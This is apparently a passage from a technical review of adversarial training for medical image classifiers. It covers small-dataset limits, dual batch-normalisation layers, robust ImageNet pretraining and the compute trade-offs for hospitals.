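Theory gives another reason to expect difficulty with small datasets. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, even for simple artificial data. This holds for every type of model and training method, so a larger network can't make up for the missing examples. *MIRST-DM* (2022), which works with a small set of breast ultrasound images, reports that established methods don't achieve their usual robustness on small medical datasets because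 a smooth boundary between classes is hard to reach in training. Its remedy is to train on several images from each run of the attack instead of only the last.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports results for adversarially trained networks on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The attack is AutoAttack at 4/255. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, so random guessing scores 50% with two classes and about 9% with eleven. The numbers of training images and classes are those of the standard MedMNIST datasets.

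| Images | Training images | Classes | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | about 90,000 | 9 | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Retinal OCT | about 97,500 | 4 | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT | about 13,900 | 11 | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Chest X-ray | about 4,700 | 2 | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 2 | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Adversarial training worked to some extent on every set, since networks that relied on non-robust features scored 0% under the same attack. The result on the smallest set was only 15 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the X-rays and 34 or more for the other three. But results were better on the abdominal scans than on two much larger sets, so the number of images isn't the only influence. The two-class results may be too high, because parts of AutoAttack need at least three or four classes.

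### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* addresses the loss of clean accuracy by changing batch normalisation. Suppose one channel of a network has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. A shared layer that receives equal numbers of both calculates a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, so it maps a typical clean value of 2 to −0.3 instead of 0.

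The team avoided this by giving ResNet-50 two sets of normalisation layers. Each batch of clean images goes through the first set, and PGD-attacked copies go through the second. Both paths share all other weights, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The attack took 10 steps at ε = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255.

The team used 191,027 chest X-rays, 6,691 patches from lung CT scans and 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans. Ordinary adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on clean CT and MRI images, and lowered it less on clean X-rays. When adversarial training used two sets of normalisation layers, the team found no significant difference from standard training on any of the three datasets.

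The test behind that finding could easily have missed a modest loss, because the X-ray test set had only 202 images and the team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network was slightly worse than the standard one at detecting an enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis. It was also less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the training X-rays.

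The team also trained on 1% (1,910) and 10% (19,103) of the X-rays. For an enlarged heart, oedema and pneumothorax, ordinary adversarial training did about as well with 10% of the images as with all of them. With separate normalisation layers, the AUC kept rising with more images. A shared normalisation layer may therefore prevent a network from benefiting from more data.

A hospital would still need to check robustness separately. It can't know whether an incoming image has been attacked, so it has to choose one set of normalisation layers and use it for all images, and an attacker would target the network running with those layers. The team's main robustness curve is for ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't show that the layers with the best clean accuracy also withstand attack.

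The study tested only ResNet-50, but one finding bears on size. After ordinary adversarial training, about the first 35 layers produced very similar features, and the team suggests that the network was behaving like a shallower one. Some of its depth may have been unnecessary, but the similarity doesn't prove that a developer could remove those layers. The team also links the similarity to the loss of accuracy.

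### Medical comparisons of different networks

Rodriguez and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size in medical imaging. They adversarially trained ResNets of different sizes, and the ranking of the networks depended on the task. Other studies compare networks that differ in more than size. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) adversarially trains two networks with very different designs, WideResNet-28-10 (about 36 million parameters) and MobileNetV2 (about 2 million), on fundus photographs and skin images. The survey also reports an improvement on tasks where an image can have several labels, and suggests that small perturbations act as extra training images because medical images have similar backgrounds.

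*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) adversarially trained a vision transformer, ResNet-50 and VGG16 on skin images. The transformer's accuracy on attacked images recovered to 90.0%. In the earlier kidney cancer study, however, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better than a transformer, so neither architecture has a consistent advantage.

Developers can also adjust the training to limit the loss of clean accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, attribute this loss partly to using one fixed perturbation size for every image. Their method adapts the size during training, and they report better robustness and a smaller loss of clean performance for several CNNs on a public set of skin images.

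### Starting from adversarially trained weights

A hospital with few images could start from weights that others have trained adversarially on a large dataset such as ImageNet. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) introduced this approach and improved on the best robust accuracy of the time by about 10 percentage points. RobustBench lists their WideResNet-28-10 at 54.9% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' larger WideResNet-34-10. Better starting weights therefore mattered more than the difference in size, although other training details may have contributed.

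The developer has to continue adversarial training during fine-tuning to get this benefit. Bortsova and colleagues report that ordinary ImageNet weights gave no such improvement in the same study. Developers therefore shouldn't expect the standard practice of downloading ImageNet weights to make adversarial training more effective, even if it improves clean accuracy.

Robust ImageNet weights are available for networks of several sizes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses adversarially trained versions of ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and 17 other robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench. The first four were all trained with three-step PGD and a perturbation limit of 4/255, but ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and weaker augmentation. Comparing medical networks fine-tuned from these weights would therefore mix the effects of size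 and pretraining. To isolate size, a developer would need two sizes of network from one family with the same adversarial pretraining.

### The trade-off for a hospital

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as standard training. This is practical for small medical datasets. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for 300 passes through 5,000 images takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, so adversarial training would take about 3 × 10¹⁷. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish the adversarial training in about two hours. With 191,000 X-rays, the same training would take about three days.

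A network with fewer parameters can need more computation to train. CBR-LargeT has fewer parameters than ResNet-50 but needs more multiplications per image, so adversarial training would take longer for it, given the same number of images and passes.

The loss of clean accuracy is likely to be a bigger concern, and it can affect either size of network. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 lost more clean accuracy than ResNet-8 on X-rays but less on OCT scans. More data can reduce the loss. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With adversarial training and 20 million extra images, the same architecture reaches 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy.

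The benefit also depends on what the attacker can access. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. PGD with full access to the network's weights lowered this to 45.8%. Attacks computed on a copy with standard training lowered it only to about 86%, while attacks computed on an independently trained copy with adversarial training lowered it to 64.2%. Adversarial training could therefore give a hospital good protection against an outsider who uses a surrogate with standard training, even if the network remains fairly weak against someone who has its weights.

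With a few thousand images, a hospital could adversarially train both a small network and a pretrained ResNet-50 at an ε of 1/255 or 2/255. It should stop training each network when accuracy on attacked validation images peaks, then compare clean and robust accuracy on separate test images. If the small network fits its attacked training images poorly, it may be too small for the task. If ResNet-50 fits them almost perfectly but does much worse on the attacked validation images, more data or stopping earlier will probably help more than a larger network.
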